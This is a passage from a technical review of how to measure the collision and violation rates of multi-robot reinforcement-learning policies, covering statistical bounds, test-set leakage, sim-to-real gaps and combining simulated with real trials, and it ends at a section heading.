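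Testers should report results from scenarios designed to cause failures separately from results on ordinary ones. Ruan and colleagues designed their scenarios this way, and report collision rates 6.2 percentage points higher as a success of the method. Such results do not estimate everyday risk, even when unavoidable collisions are excluded, and a 2% limit chosen for ordinary flights has no clear meaning for them.

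## How many scenarios a score needs, and how test sets leak

A tester has to estimate the collision rate to apply a 2% collision limit, and a short test can miss collisions altogether. A team that collides in 5% of its flights has a 19% chance of completing 32 flights without a collision, because $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a team breaks a constraint with probability $p$ in each flight, and the flights are independent. The chance of $n$ flights without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the tester can rule out every value of $p$ that would have made such a record very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the values that remain satisfy

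$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The right-hand side is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. For more than about 30 flights it is close to $3/n$.

| Flights without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Trials with real drones often include no more flights than the first two rows of the table. Bounding the violation rate at 1% takes at least 299 flights without a violation, and a 1% rate would still mean two violations a day for a team that flies 200 swaps a day. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 flights, or about 250 hours of testing at five minutes per flight, including the time to reset the drones. If one flight has a violation, the 1% bound takes 473 flights instead of 299.

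The formula applies when each result is either a violation or not. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists more general methods, such as Hoeffding's inequality, which also work for graded scores between 0 and 1. Their bounds can be much looser: after 32 clean flights, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 22%, while the formula gives 8.9%.

A trial here is one flight of the whole team, so 32 flights by four drones count as 32 trials, not 128. The flights must also be drawn independently from the conditions the bound is meant to cover. If all 32 take place in one room, the bound applies only to that room.

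### Training seed, scenario and chance

Test results vary for three reasons. Training the same algorithm with different random seeds produces different policies. Some scenarios are harder than others. And the same policy can succeed in one run of a scenario and fail in another, for instance because of sensor noise.

Suppose a researcher trains three policies with the same algorithm and flies each of them once in the same 32 scenarios. This makes 96 runs, as many as there were behind each GCBF+ result. They are not 96 independent tests, because an unusually bad policy affects 32 of them and an unusually hard scenario affects three. For $S$ policies and $C$ scenarios, the standard error of the average is given by

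$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{S\,C}.$$

$\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation between trained policies, $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation between scenarios, and $\sigma_E$ covers the remaining variation, including chance within a scenario. Only the last term shrinks with the total number of runs.

If an algorithm has an average violation rate of 10% and each result is either 0 or 1, the results have a total standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If $\sigma_S$ is 9 points and $\sigma_C$ is 15, that leaves about 24 for $\sigma_E$.

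| Design | Runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 96 independent tests | 96 | 3.1 |
| 3 policies, 32 scenarios | 96 | 6.3 |
| 3 policies, 1,000 scenarios | 3,000 | 5.2 |
| 10 policies, 32 scenarios | 320 | 4.1 |

The 96 test runs give about as much information as 22 independent ones. Testing the three policies in 1,000 scenarios helps less than training seven more policies, but training usually takes more compute. Cobbe and colleagues report that one training run on a Procgen game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so ten runs for each of the 16 games would take about 3,840 hours. They used three or four runs per game.

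The right unit to count depends on the claim. An operator who installs one particular policy needs to know how that policy varies between scenarios, and the other training runs are irrelevant. A claim about the algorithm has to cover policies that nobody has trained yet. Suppose none of the 96 test runs had a violation. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the violation rate. For one particular policy, which flew in 32 scenarios, the bound is 8.9%. For the algorithm, the tester has seen three training runs, none of which produced an unsafe policy, and the same formula with $n = 3$ gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of training runs that would produce one.

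When there are some violations, a *bootstrap* can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the data at both levels:

1. Draw three of the three policies at random, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 32 of the 32 scenarios in the same way.
3. Average the results for all combinations of the drawn policies and scenarios.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

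With only three policies, this interval tends to be too narrow because it cannot extend beyond the result of the worst one. If there are no violations, every resample averages zero and the interval has no width, so the tester has to use the zero-failure bound.

Tetteh and Fleming report that catastrophes on MetaDrive's medium map fell from 41% with the baseline to 26% with the new method, but the uncertainty in that difference depends on whether it is calculated from episodes or training runs. Each method had five training runs, all tested on the same 20 scenario seeds. They resampled the 100 episodes individually and reported a 95% interval of −26 to −5 percentage points for the difference, which excludes zero. But the catastrophe rate ranged from 15% to 60% between the baseline's training runs, and from 15% to 40% between the new method's. An interval based on the five differences between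 runs with the same training seed extends from −44 to +14 points. The new method may still be safer, but five training runs are too few to establish it.

Having few training runs also limits what a significance test can show. Tetteh and Fleming use a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate them at least as clearly as the actual division. With three runs per method, there are 20 possible divisions, so the $p$-value cannot be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With five runs against three, the minimum is 1/56, or about 0.018.

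### What robotics researchers report

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues warned against single figures based on a few training runs. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), they recommended confidence intervals, robust averages such as the interquartile mean, and *performance profiles*, which plot the share of runs that exceed each score. A performance profile shows the worst runs, which the interquartile mean leaves out.

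Current practice is uneven. *Physical AI* cites an audit that found many reported improvements on LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark, were not statistically significant. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, notes that the RoboArena project made hundreds of pairwise comparisons of policies at seven institutions without reporting confidence intervals. Another benchmark, The Colosseum, used one training seed and one evaluation seed per baseline.

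Other groups report their uncertainty but run few trials. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten episodes per task, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints the 95% interval for every possible result of ten trials. Ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and no successes with a rate as high as 28%. For ten trials without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate, slightly below the 28% implied by the printed intervals, which are two-sided and use an approximation.

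A common approach is to treat every run as an independent trial. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) does this and also pools results from different tasks. Its intervals show how uncertain the average over those tasks is, but not how the policy would do on other tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about unseen objects requires resampling objects, so the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts. Similarly, 1,000 drone flights in five new rooms count as a sample of five rooms.

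Episodes can depend on one another even within a single scenario. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, the simulator does not reset between jobs, so a misplaced part can affect the next job. The paper recommends using whole runs as the statistical unit, and warns that the standard corrections for dependence can be unreliable when there are few runs. The same applies to drones that patrol a building for hours, since one blocked corridor can cause several near misses.

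Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials. A tester who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every flight, and stops as soon as it favours one policy, will too often find a difference that isn't there. A sequential test uses stricter thresholds, so the tester can check at any time while keeping the overall error rate at the chosen level. *Physical AI* cites one that saves up to 32% of trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a comparison that took 18 trials with graded scores and would have taken 80 with success or failure alone.

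A graded safety score could be the smallest distance between any two drones during a flight. This would distinguish two policies long before either has a collision. However, a policy that reliably keeps a narrow margin may collide less often than one that usually keeps a wide margin but occasionally keeps none, so the distance can't replace the collision count.

### Guarantees from the training scenarios themselves

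PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") derives a guarantee for new environments from the training environments, without a held-out test. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied it to robots. Their algorithms learn a probability distribution over policies by minimising an upper bound on the expected cost in new environments. They tested it on simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and on a small drone flying among real obstacles.

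A standard bound of this type, for costs between 0 and 1, is

$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

$P$ is the learned distribution over policies. $C_{\text{train}}$ is its average cost in the $N$ training environments, and $C_{\text{new}}$ is its expected cost in new ones. The *prior* $P_0$ is a distribution over policies that the designers fix before they see the training environments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far training has moved $P$ from $P_0$. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of training environments. The more a policy depends on the particular environments it trained in, the larger the divergence and the weaker the guarantee.

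Suppose the designers start with 1,000 candidate policies, give them equal prior weight, fly all of them in the same 1,000 random rooms, and pick the best one. The divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If the chosen policy has a violation in 3% of the rooms and $\delta$ is 0.05, the bound is $3\% + 8.4\% = 11.4\%$. Reducing the 8.4% term to 1% would take about 81,000 rooms.

For a policy without violations in training, a sharper version of the theorem gives

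$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; 1 - \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{N}\Big),$$

which is 1.4% in this example. The zero-failure bound has the same form, with $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ in the numerator instead of 14.1, and for 1,000 held-out rooms it gives 0.30%. The difference is the price of choosing the policy and certifying it with the same rooms. When a simulator can produce new rooms cheaply, a held-out test is therefore usually the better option. PAC-Bayes bounds are more attractive when environments are scarce, for instance when each is a scan of a real building and the designers want to train on all of them.

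Both kinds of bound require the new environments to come from the same distribution as the environments used to compute the bound. If the training rooms had no doorways, $C_{\text{train}}$ contains no information about doorways, and adding more rooms from the same distribution won't change that. Adding the total variation distance between the old and new distributions to the bound would extend the guarantee, but only where that distance is known. The guarantee also stops holding when another company's drones enter the environment.

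### Searching for failures

Random scenarios are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If three drones meet in a doorway in one flight out of 1,000, and the team crashes in 30% of those flights and in no others, the crash rate is 0.03%. A test of 1,000 ordinary flights then has only a 26% chance of including a crash. A tester who sets up the doorway meeting in half of the 1,000 flights will see about 150 crashes.

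The raw crash rate in that test is 15%, which is 500 times too high. *Importance sampling* corrects it by giving each flight a weight, the probability of its scenario in normal use divided by its probability in the test:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(c_i)}{G(c_i)}\,V(\pi, c_i).$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of scenarios in normal use, $G$ is the distribution the tester draws from, and $V$ is 1 for a flight with a violation. A doorway flight has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $150 \times 0.002 / 1000 = 0.03\%$, which is the correct rate. Its standard error is about 0.002 percentage points. A test with flights drawn from $P$ would need about 590,000 of them to be as precise.

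Reweighting is this precise only for dangers the tester already knew about, and it gives little information about dangers the search missed. Each of the 500 ordinary flights in the test has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate from 0.03% to 0.23%. Even if none of them crashes, the zero-failure bound allows a crash rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary scenarios, twenty times the estimate.

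Many search methods do not allow reweighting. One is ScenePilot, a method from Ruan and colleagues that trains the surrounding traffic to cause crashes. It trains for 3,000 episodes on each of ten routes per traffic situation and keeps the ten most dangerous episodes from each route. If a car crashed in 1% of the episodes, there would be 30 crashes per route to choose from. The reported collision rate of 89.3% comes from replaying the selected episodes with three driving policies. To turn it into a crash rate on real roads, a tester would need to know the probability of each episode in real traffic and correct for selecting episodes by their outcome. Ruan and colleagues do not attempt this, and their purpose does not require it.

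The rate also depends on the settings of the search. ScenePilot has a threshold for how far a situation must stay from being physically unsolvable. During training, 37.6% of episodes ended in a collision when the threshold was between 0 and 0.1, and none did when it was 0.35.

Searched scenarios can be misleading even for ranking policies. Ruan and colleagues ran their search against a policy trained with an algorithm called SAC, then replayed the results with that policy and with two others, trained with PPO and TD3. They did the same with scenarios from ChatScene, a rival generator:

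| Source of scenarios | SAC policy | PPO policy | TD3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScenePilot | 94.6% collisions | 88.5% | 85.0% |
| ChatScene | 82.5% collisions | 81.1% | 85.6% |

In the ScenePilot scenarios, the SAC policy looks the most dangerous and the TD3 policy the safest, but in the ChatScene scenarios the TD3 policy looks the most dangerous. A policy is at a disadvantage in scenarios that a search developed against it, so a fair comparison would search against each policy separately with the same amount of compute.

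The scenarios are well suited to finding and repairing faults, even if nobody knows how often they occur. Further training on ScenePilot scenarios from eight routes reduced the SAC policy's collision rate in dangerous scenarios on the two remaining routes from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on ChatScene scenarios reduced it to 13.4%.

### How test scenarios leak into training

All these calculations assume that the test scenarios played no part in producing the policy, but this can fail by accident. According to Tetteh and Fleming, MetaDrive picks a scenario number by dividing the random seed by the total number of scenarios and taking the remainder. The default total is 100, so their test seeds, 10000 to 10019, selected scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. In the first results, both methods had catastrophes in about 40% of episodes.

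Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of scenarios to 10,000 and say that this made the test scenarios new, but their formula doesn't guarantee it. The formula divides the seed by the number of scenarios and uses the remainder to pick the scenario, so test seeds starting at 10,000 still lead to scenarios 0 to 19. These are new only if training didn't happen to use them. If training had drawn 2,000 times at random from the 10,000 scenarios, each test scenario would have had an 18% chance of appearing in training. It would be safer to have 20,000 scenarios and train only on the first 10,000.

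The leak is also an odd explanation for the first results, because testing on familiar scenarios normally makes a policy look better. The correction also raised the number of training scenarios from 100 to as many as 10,000, and the greater variety may account for some of the improvement. The episode does show how easily seeds that look far apart can refer to the same scenario. The search for an error began because the first results were disappointing, and it might not have happened if they had been good.

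Leakage also occurs when developers use test results to make choices. Suppose they save nine versions of a policy during training, test each in 40 held-out scenarios and report the best. If all nine have a true collision rate of 12% and their results are independent, the best will have two collisions on average, so the reported rate will be about 5%. In practice the versions resemble one another, so the effect is smaller. After the additional training, Ruan and colleagues reported the saved version with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They name no separate set of scenarios for this choice, and their test had about 40 cases per traffic situation. Selection cannot explain a fall from 85.4% to 7.2%, but it could have affected the smaller difference between 7.2% and 13.4%.

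A public test set has the same problem on a larger scale. If 50 research groups each test a different method in the same 50 scenarios, and every method has a true success rate of 80%, the best published result will be about 92%. Later groups copy the apparent winner's settings, and over the years the field adapts to those 50 scenarios without anyone having trained on them.

Each remedy has a cost:

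| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the contents of training and test scenarios, not their seeds | Accidental overlap | Little computing, but someone has to decide when two similar rooms count as the same |
| Keep a third set of scenarios for choosing settings and versions | Tuning on the test set | More scenarios, and restraint in using the final set only once |
| Generate new test scenarios for every evaluation | Adaptation to a public set | Earlier methods need retesting before anyone can compare them |
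| Keep the test scenarios on a server that runs submitted policies | Training and tuning on the test set | The organisers pay for the computing and must limit submissions, since each score reveals something about the test |

Generating new scenarios is the easiest remedy in simulation. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of each Procgen game and testing on the full range of levels the generator can produce, so a test level will rarely repeat a training level. They believe that more than 99% of the levels are solvable but do not guarantee it. In a safety test, a 0.1% limit on violations is meaningless if up to 1% of the scenarios are impossible.

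New scenarios are expensive when they come from real buildings or recorded traffic, so organisers have to ration them. They could replace a fifth of the test set each year and use the other four fifths to compare scores across years. A policy that does much better on the old scenarios than on equally difficult new ones has probably adapted to the old ones.

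## From simulation to deployment

A simulated test measures the policy with simulated motors, radios and people, no matter how many new scenarios it uses. Real ones behave differently, which creates a difference between a policy's results in simulation and on physical systems, called the sim-to-real gap. Moving to hardware is another change of environment, and it is expensive to test because every real flight needs a room, working drones and someone to reset them.

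### How a safe policy becomes unsafe on hardware

The effect of delay is the easiest to calculate. Suppose two wheeled robots, each with a radius of 5 centimetres, drive straight at each other at 1 metre per second, so they close at 2 metres per second. They touch when their centres are 10 centimetres apart. If 0.1 seconds pass between measuring the distance and braking, the robots move 20 centimetres closer before they brake. A policy that starts braking only when it measures 30 centimetres between centres is therefore too late, because the robots are touching by the time they brake.

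A policy trained without delay can learn this kind of mistake. If each robot brakes at 4 metres per second squared, they need a 25-centimetre gap to stop, so in the simulator they can safely wait to brake until their centres are 35 centimetres apart. On hardware, the robots close 20 of those 25 centimetres during the delay. They then collide at 1.8 metres per second, only a tenth slower than if they had not braked.

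Messages between robots add to the delay. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one-tenth-scale cars that broadcast their position, speed and intended action ten times a second. The latest message can therefore be 0.1 seconds old before any transmission delay, and the researchers added up to 0.3 seconds more. At a closing speed of 2 metres per second, the gap between two cars shrinks by 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds, and by another 20 centimetres for each lost message. If 5% of messages were lost independently, each link would lose three in a row about every quarter of an hour, and more often if interference blocked several at once.

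Position errors can make the gap between two robots look larger than it is. If each robot's estimated position can be off by 3 centimetres, two robots that are touching may appear to have a gap of 6 centimetres between them.

The simulated dynamics can also be too simple. In the simplest models, a drone accelerates sideways immediately on command, but a real quadcopter has to tilt first. Its propellers also push air down onto any drone below, so ignoring this disturbance causes larger errors as drones fly closer together. Motors also have limits, which tighten as the battery drains. If the two robots can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, they need 33 centimetres to stop instead of 25.

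With the delay, the position errors and the weaker brakes combined, the robots must start braking at about 69 centimetres, almost twice the distance that was enough in the simulator. A generous safety margin might have covered any one of these errors alone.

The behaviour of people and other vehicles is harder to quantify. A simulated pedestrian follows a programmed rule, such as walking at constant speed towards a goal. A real pedestrian may stop to watch the drones, or may step back to let one pass just as it swerves in the same direction.

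### Errors that the whole team shares

Suppose two drones approach each other and either could prevent a collision by swerving, but each fails to react in 1% of encounters. If the failures are independent, both drones fail in 0.01% of encounters. If they have a common cause, such as a laptop that computes the commands for both drones and sometimes stalls, both fail in 1% of encounters, and collisions are a hundred times as common.

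Many sim-to-real errors are shared by all the drones, because every drone runs a policy trained in the same simulator. In the narrow corridor, two drones flying at 2 metres per second needed half a metre each to stop. If braking power varies between drones, one may need 62.5 centimetres and the other 37.5, which still adds up to a metre. If the simulator overestimated the braking power of all drones, both need 62.5 centimetres, and the total rises to 1.25 metres, so a metre is too short.

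Shared errors are also harder to find by testing. An afternoon of flights reveals differences between individual drones, but a calibration error in the tracking system is the same in every flight that afternoon, so 32 flights test only one calibration.

An error shared by all the robots can do less harm than independent errors. If the tracking system places every drone 5 centimetres too far east, the measured distances between drones are still correct, although those to the walls are not. If one drone's failure is enough to cause a collision, four drones that each fail independently in 1% of flights put 3.9% of flights at risk, compared with 1% if they all fail together. Shared errors do the most damage where safety depends on one robot compensating for another's mistake.

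### Hardware tests and what they left out

The developers of three methods that scaled well in simulation also tested them on small robots. None of the trials in the table had a collision:

| Method | Task | Robots | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF+ | Swapping places | 6 drones | 32 |
| GCBF+ | Swapping places among static obstacles | 6 drones | 8 |
| Def-MARL | Passing a narrow corridor | 3 drones | 16 |
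| Def-MARL | Passing the same corridor | 7 drones | 9 |
| Def-MARL | Keeping a moving drone in view | 2 drones | 16 |
| SS-MARL | Driving to goals | 3 wheeled vehicles | 1 |
| SS-MARL | Driving to goals | 6 wheeled vehicles | 1 |

Even the longest series, the 32 swaps, is compatible with a collision rate of up to 8.9%. The two SS-MARL runs, taken together, would be compatible with a rate of up to 78%.

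In the GCBF+ trials, Zhang and colleagues flew Crazyflie quadcopters in a space tracked by four base stations at its corners. The control policy ran on a laptop, where a single program received the drones' positions and velocities and computed commands for all of them 50 times a second. The drones carried no lidar, so the researchers computed the lidar readings from the drones' known positions. The trials therefore tested the policy with real motors, air and radio links to the laptop, but not with noisy obstacle sensors, messages between drones or onboard computing.

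The policy was trained on a model in which each command sets the drone's acceleration directly. To run it on a Crazyflie, the laptop used this model to calculate the drone's position and velocity 50 milliseconds ahead, then sent them to the drone's own controller as targets. The policy therefore didn't need to account for most of the real drone's dynamics, as long as the drone followed the targets closely enough.

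Zhang and colleagues also tested the drones with moving objects. A person carried a drone-sized obstacle on a tripod along a path the drones did not know in advance, moving no faster than the drones' top speed. In another test, four drones took off from small wheeled robots driving in a circle, and each landed on the robot that had started opposite it. The paper reports no collisions in these tests but does not give the number of trials.

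Zhang and colleagues used much the same equipment for Def-MARL. A laptop again ran all the policies, but gave each one only the information that its drone would have had locally. This setup tests whether local information is enough, but not what happens when messages between drones arrive late. The corridor was the same size in the test with seven drones as in the test with three, so the drones were more crowded.

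The Def-MARL trials also tested decentralised model predictive control, and its results show that the tasks were not trivial. This method, which relies on a simple prediction of the other drones' motion, completed only 62.5% of the corridor trials, even though the researchers had assigned each drone its goal in advance. When the task was to keep a moving drone in view, it stayed safe in only 43.75% of trials. With 16 trials per method, chance would rarely produce differences this large. A drone counted as unsafe if it entered another's safety radius, which was wider than the drone itself, so the researchers could record violations without damaging any drones.

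Du and colleagues tested SS-MARL on miniature vehicles that can move in any direction. The policy received the vehicles' positions from a motion capture system, together with randomly generated obstacles. As with GCBF+, its commands applied to an ideal model, and a separate controller made the vehicles follow that model. The vehicles' paths nearly matched the model's. This supports using such a controller on slow vehicles in a laboratory, but two runs provide little evidence of how often it fails.

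Smith and colleagues used a more complete setup, in which the cars carried their own computers, lidar, cameras and motion sensors, and shared information by radio. In their Real-Sim-Real framework, designers first establish what the real cars can sense, transmit and do, then give the simulated cars the same observations and actions. They train the policy in the driving simulator CARLA, with delayed information from neighbouring cars, and transfer it to the real cars with its parameters frozen. The policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or braking, and a safety filter checks it.

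Tests on public roads have involved many more vehicles. In 2022, a traffic-smoothing experiment near Nashville put 100 cars with automated speed control, part of it trained by reinforcement learning, among ordinary motorway traffic. It aimed to dampen stop-and-go waves, so the main outcomes were traffic flow and energy use. A large fleet can still provide only weak evidence about safety. If 100 cars each drove 100 kilometres without a crash, the result would rule out only crash rates above about one in 3,300 kilometres, and human drivers crash much less often than that.

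### Comparing simulated and real violation rates

Measuring the gap between simulation and deployment directly requires running the same policy in matching simulated and real scenarios, with enough trials of each. The GCBF+ and SS-MARL tests don't provide such a measurement, and the Def-MARL and Real-Sim-Real tests provide only rough comparisons.

In simulation, Def-MARL had a per-agent safety rate of 97.9% in the corridor task with three agents, which means that between 2.1% and 6.3% of episodes had a violation. On hardware, all 16 trials were free of violations, but 16 trials are too few to show that the real drones were safer. If violations were as frequent on hardware as in simulation, 16 clean trials would still occur between 35% and 71% of the time. A violation rate twice as high could also easily have gone unnoticed.

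Smith and colleagues report collision counts from both settings. The real cars drove on a three-lane road and a two-lane oval, with no obstacles, one or two:

| Version | Simulation, 50 episodes | Real three-lane road, by number of obstacles (0 / 1 / 2) | Real oval, by number of obstacles (0 / 1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Without safety filter | 42 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
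| Without communication | not listed under this name | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 |

In both simulation and the real-world tests, the full method had no collisions and the version without the filter had many, so the simulator correctly predicted which version would be safer. The number of real runs is not reported, so it is unclear whether the simulator also predicted the collision rate. Without the filter, the simulated cars had 0.84 collisions per episode. The real cars had 12 collisions over the six conditions, which would be two per run with one run per condition, or 0.2 per run with ten. The simulated road also had a different layout from the real ones.

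In simulation, a version listed as "Robust MARL" had 28 collisions in 50 episodes. This result is hard to interpret because, according to the notes, the version had the safety filter and no communication delay, while the discussion suggests that it had the filter but no communication. If the discussion is right, the filter alone did not reliably prevent collisions.

Collision counts also don't show how much of the safety came from the filter. Across all the real trials, the filter changed the proposed action in about 14.2% of steps (11.4% with communication and 18.7% without). It intervened mostly when a car approached fast while its information was late, when the car in front braked before the information arrived, or when the cars misjudged their lanes. Testers who log these interventions in both simulation and real trials can measure the gap between the two from every run, long before there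 are enough collisions to compare.

### Remedies and their costs

Domain randomisation, which means randomly varying the simulator's physics during training, can make a policy overly cautious. Suppose the designers don't know the drones' braking power and draw it from between 3 and 5 metres per second squared. A policy without memory can't identify a drone's braking power, so to be safe it has to allow for the weakest brakes. At 2 metres per second it leaves 67 centimetres to stop, although a drone with the strongest brakes needs only 40. A policy with memory can adapt, which reduces the excess caution. Smith and colleagues object that randomisation makes training much more expensive. Randomisation also covers only the quantities that the designers thought to vary.

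Alternatively, the designers can measure the real robots and fit the simulator to them. This avoids unnecessary caution, but a simulator can match the measurements and still model the robot incorrectly. Suppose a real drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds. From 2 metres per second, it stops in 70 centimetres. A simulator without the delay reproduces that distance if its designers set the deceleration to 2.86 metres per second squared. But from 1 metre per second, the simulated drone stops in 17.5 centimetres and the real one in 22.5. A policy trained in that simulator would start braking 5 centimetres too late at the lower speed. Measuring at several speeds would reveal the error. Wear and battery charge also change the correct simulator settings, so the designers have to repeat the measurements.

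Wider safety margins need less knowledge about the cause of an error. The safety filter in Smith and colleagues' cars requires

$$x_{\text{front}} - x_{\text{own}} - c\,v_{\text{own}} - \Delta \ge 0,$$

where $x_{\text{front}}$ and $x_{\text{own}}$ are the positions of the car in front and the car itself, $v_{\text{own}}$ is the car's own speed, $\Delta$ is a fixed gap and $c$ is a time. If $c$ is 0.4 seconds, the required gap includes the distance the car travels in 0.4 seconds. This matters because, in their algorithm, the filter itself works with delayed information. A filter that checks an old state without such a margin can approve an action that is already unsafe.

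A wider margin lowers speed or causes more stops. If the two wheeled robots can detect each other at 50 centimetres, their fastest safe closing speed is about 2.5 metres per second without a delay and 1.9 with a delay of 0.1 seconds. In simulation, the largest margin tested for Def-MARL raised the task cost by about a quarter. With the filter, Smith and colleagues' cars took about 8% longer on the three-lane road and about 15% longer on the oval. In a doorway, a margin can also prevent two robots from passing.

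Fine-tuning on hardware avoids the need to model the difference between simulation and reality, because the policy learns from the real robots. But it learns about collisions by having them, and each one may break a drone. A safety filter can prevent most of the damage during this training, though the policy then learns to rely on the filter. Fine-tuning also produces a new policy, so the earlier safety trials don't apply to it. If only some drones receive the update, the others must fly with neighbours whose behaviour has changed.

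### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

None of these remedies removes the need for real trials, but a simulator can make those trials more informative. The idea is to use the simulator for the average and the real trials to correct it. The testers simulate the policy in a large number $N$ of scenarios. They then draw $n$ more scenarios in the same way and run each of these both in simulation and on hardware. The estimate of real performance is

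$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i),$$

where $f$ is the simulated result in a scenario and $y$ is the real one. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The second term corrects the simulator's average error, so the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is systematically too optimistic.

Suppose a flight scores 1 if it has no collision and 0 otherwise. The testers simulate each scenario 20 times and use the average score as $f$. Over 10,000 scenarios, the simulated mean is 0.96. In the 40 paired scenarios, the real drones complete 35 flights without a collision, a rate of 0.875, while the simulated drones average 0.955. The difference is −0.08, so the estimate is $0.96 - 0.08 = 0.88$.

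Its standard error is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the simulated results and $\sigma_D$ is that of the differences. The simulated results can vary by at most about 0.2, so 10,000 scenarios contribute an error of no more than 0.002. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 40 pairs contribute 0.040. The 95% interval is then about 0.80 to 0.96, and a million more simulated scenarios would hardly change it. The 40 real flights by themselves would give an interval of about 0.77 to 0.98, and it would take 70 of them to match the combined estimate.

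The saving depends on whether the simulator predicts which individual scenarios go badly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results, and $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the real results, then

$$\sigma_D^2 = \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f.$$

This is smaller than $\sigma_y^2$ only if $\rho$ is greater than $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_y)$. When simulated and real results have equal variance, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. A simulator that gets the average right but cannot predict which scenarios are difficult gives a worse estimate than using the real trials alone.

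Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by multiplying the simulated results by a factor that depends on the correlation, a technique known as *control variates*. With the best factor, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\Big).$$

When $\rho = 0$, the simulator doesn't help, and the variance is the same as with the real trials alone. When $\rho = 1$, the variance is $\sigma_y^2/(N+n)$, as if every simulated run had been a real one.

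### What the method has saved in practice

The savings vary widely. Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real events, a simulated copy of each, and 781 further simulated events. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events. With a perfect simulator, it would have been as precise as one from 919. The correlation could be this high because the simulator reconstructed recorded drives under the same driving policy.

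For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and adding 400 simulated runs to 200 pairs of real and simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a network that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 pairs would be enough to match the 200 real trials. However, the 50 pairs used for training bring the total to 195, so almost nothing is saved. Their claim that the reduction in variance would otherwise have taken 38% more real tests also leaves out those 50 pairs. The variances they report imply about 6% more.

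*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested SureSim, a version of the method, on a robot arm picking up toy kitchen objects. Each test used 60 paired trials. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over a quarter of the real trials. For a more general policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over a fifth. When the researchers removed the most difficult starting position from the second test, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The policy now succeeded with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the remaining failures.

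That last result is a concern for safety tests, in which a good policy succeeds almost everywhere. Single runs may be even harder to predict for teams, which these experiments did not include. If a slight difference in starting positions decides which of four drones passes first through the middle of the room, the simulated and real flights can diverge within a second, even if the drones collide equally often in both settings. SureSim reduces this problem by using the same random seed for the policy in simulation and reality, and by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions for each real run.

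### When the combined estimate can mislead

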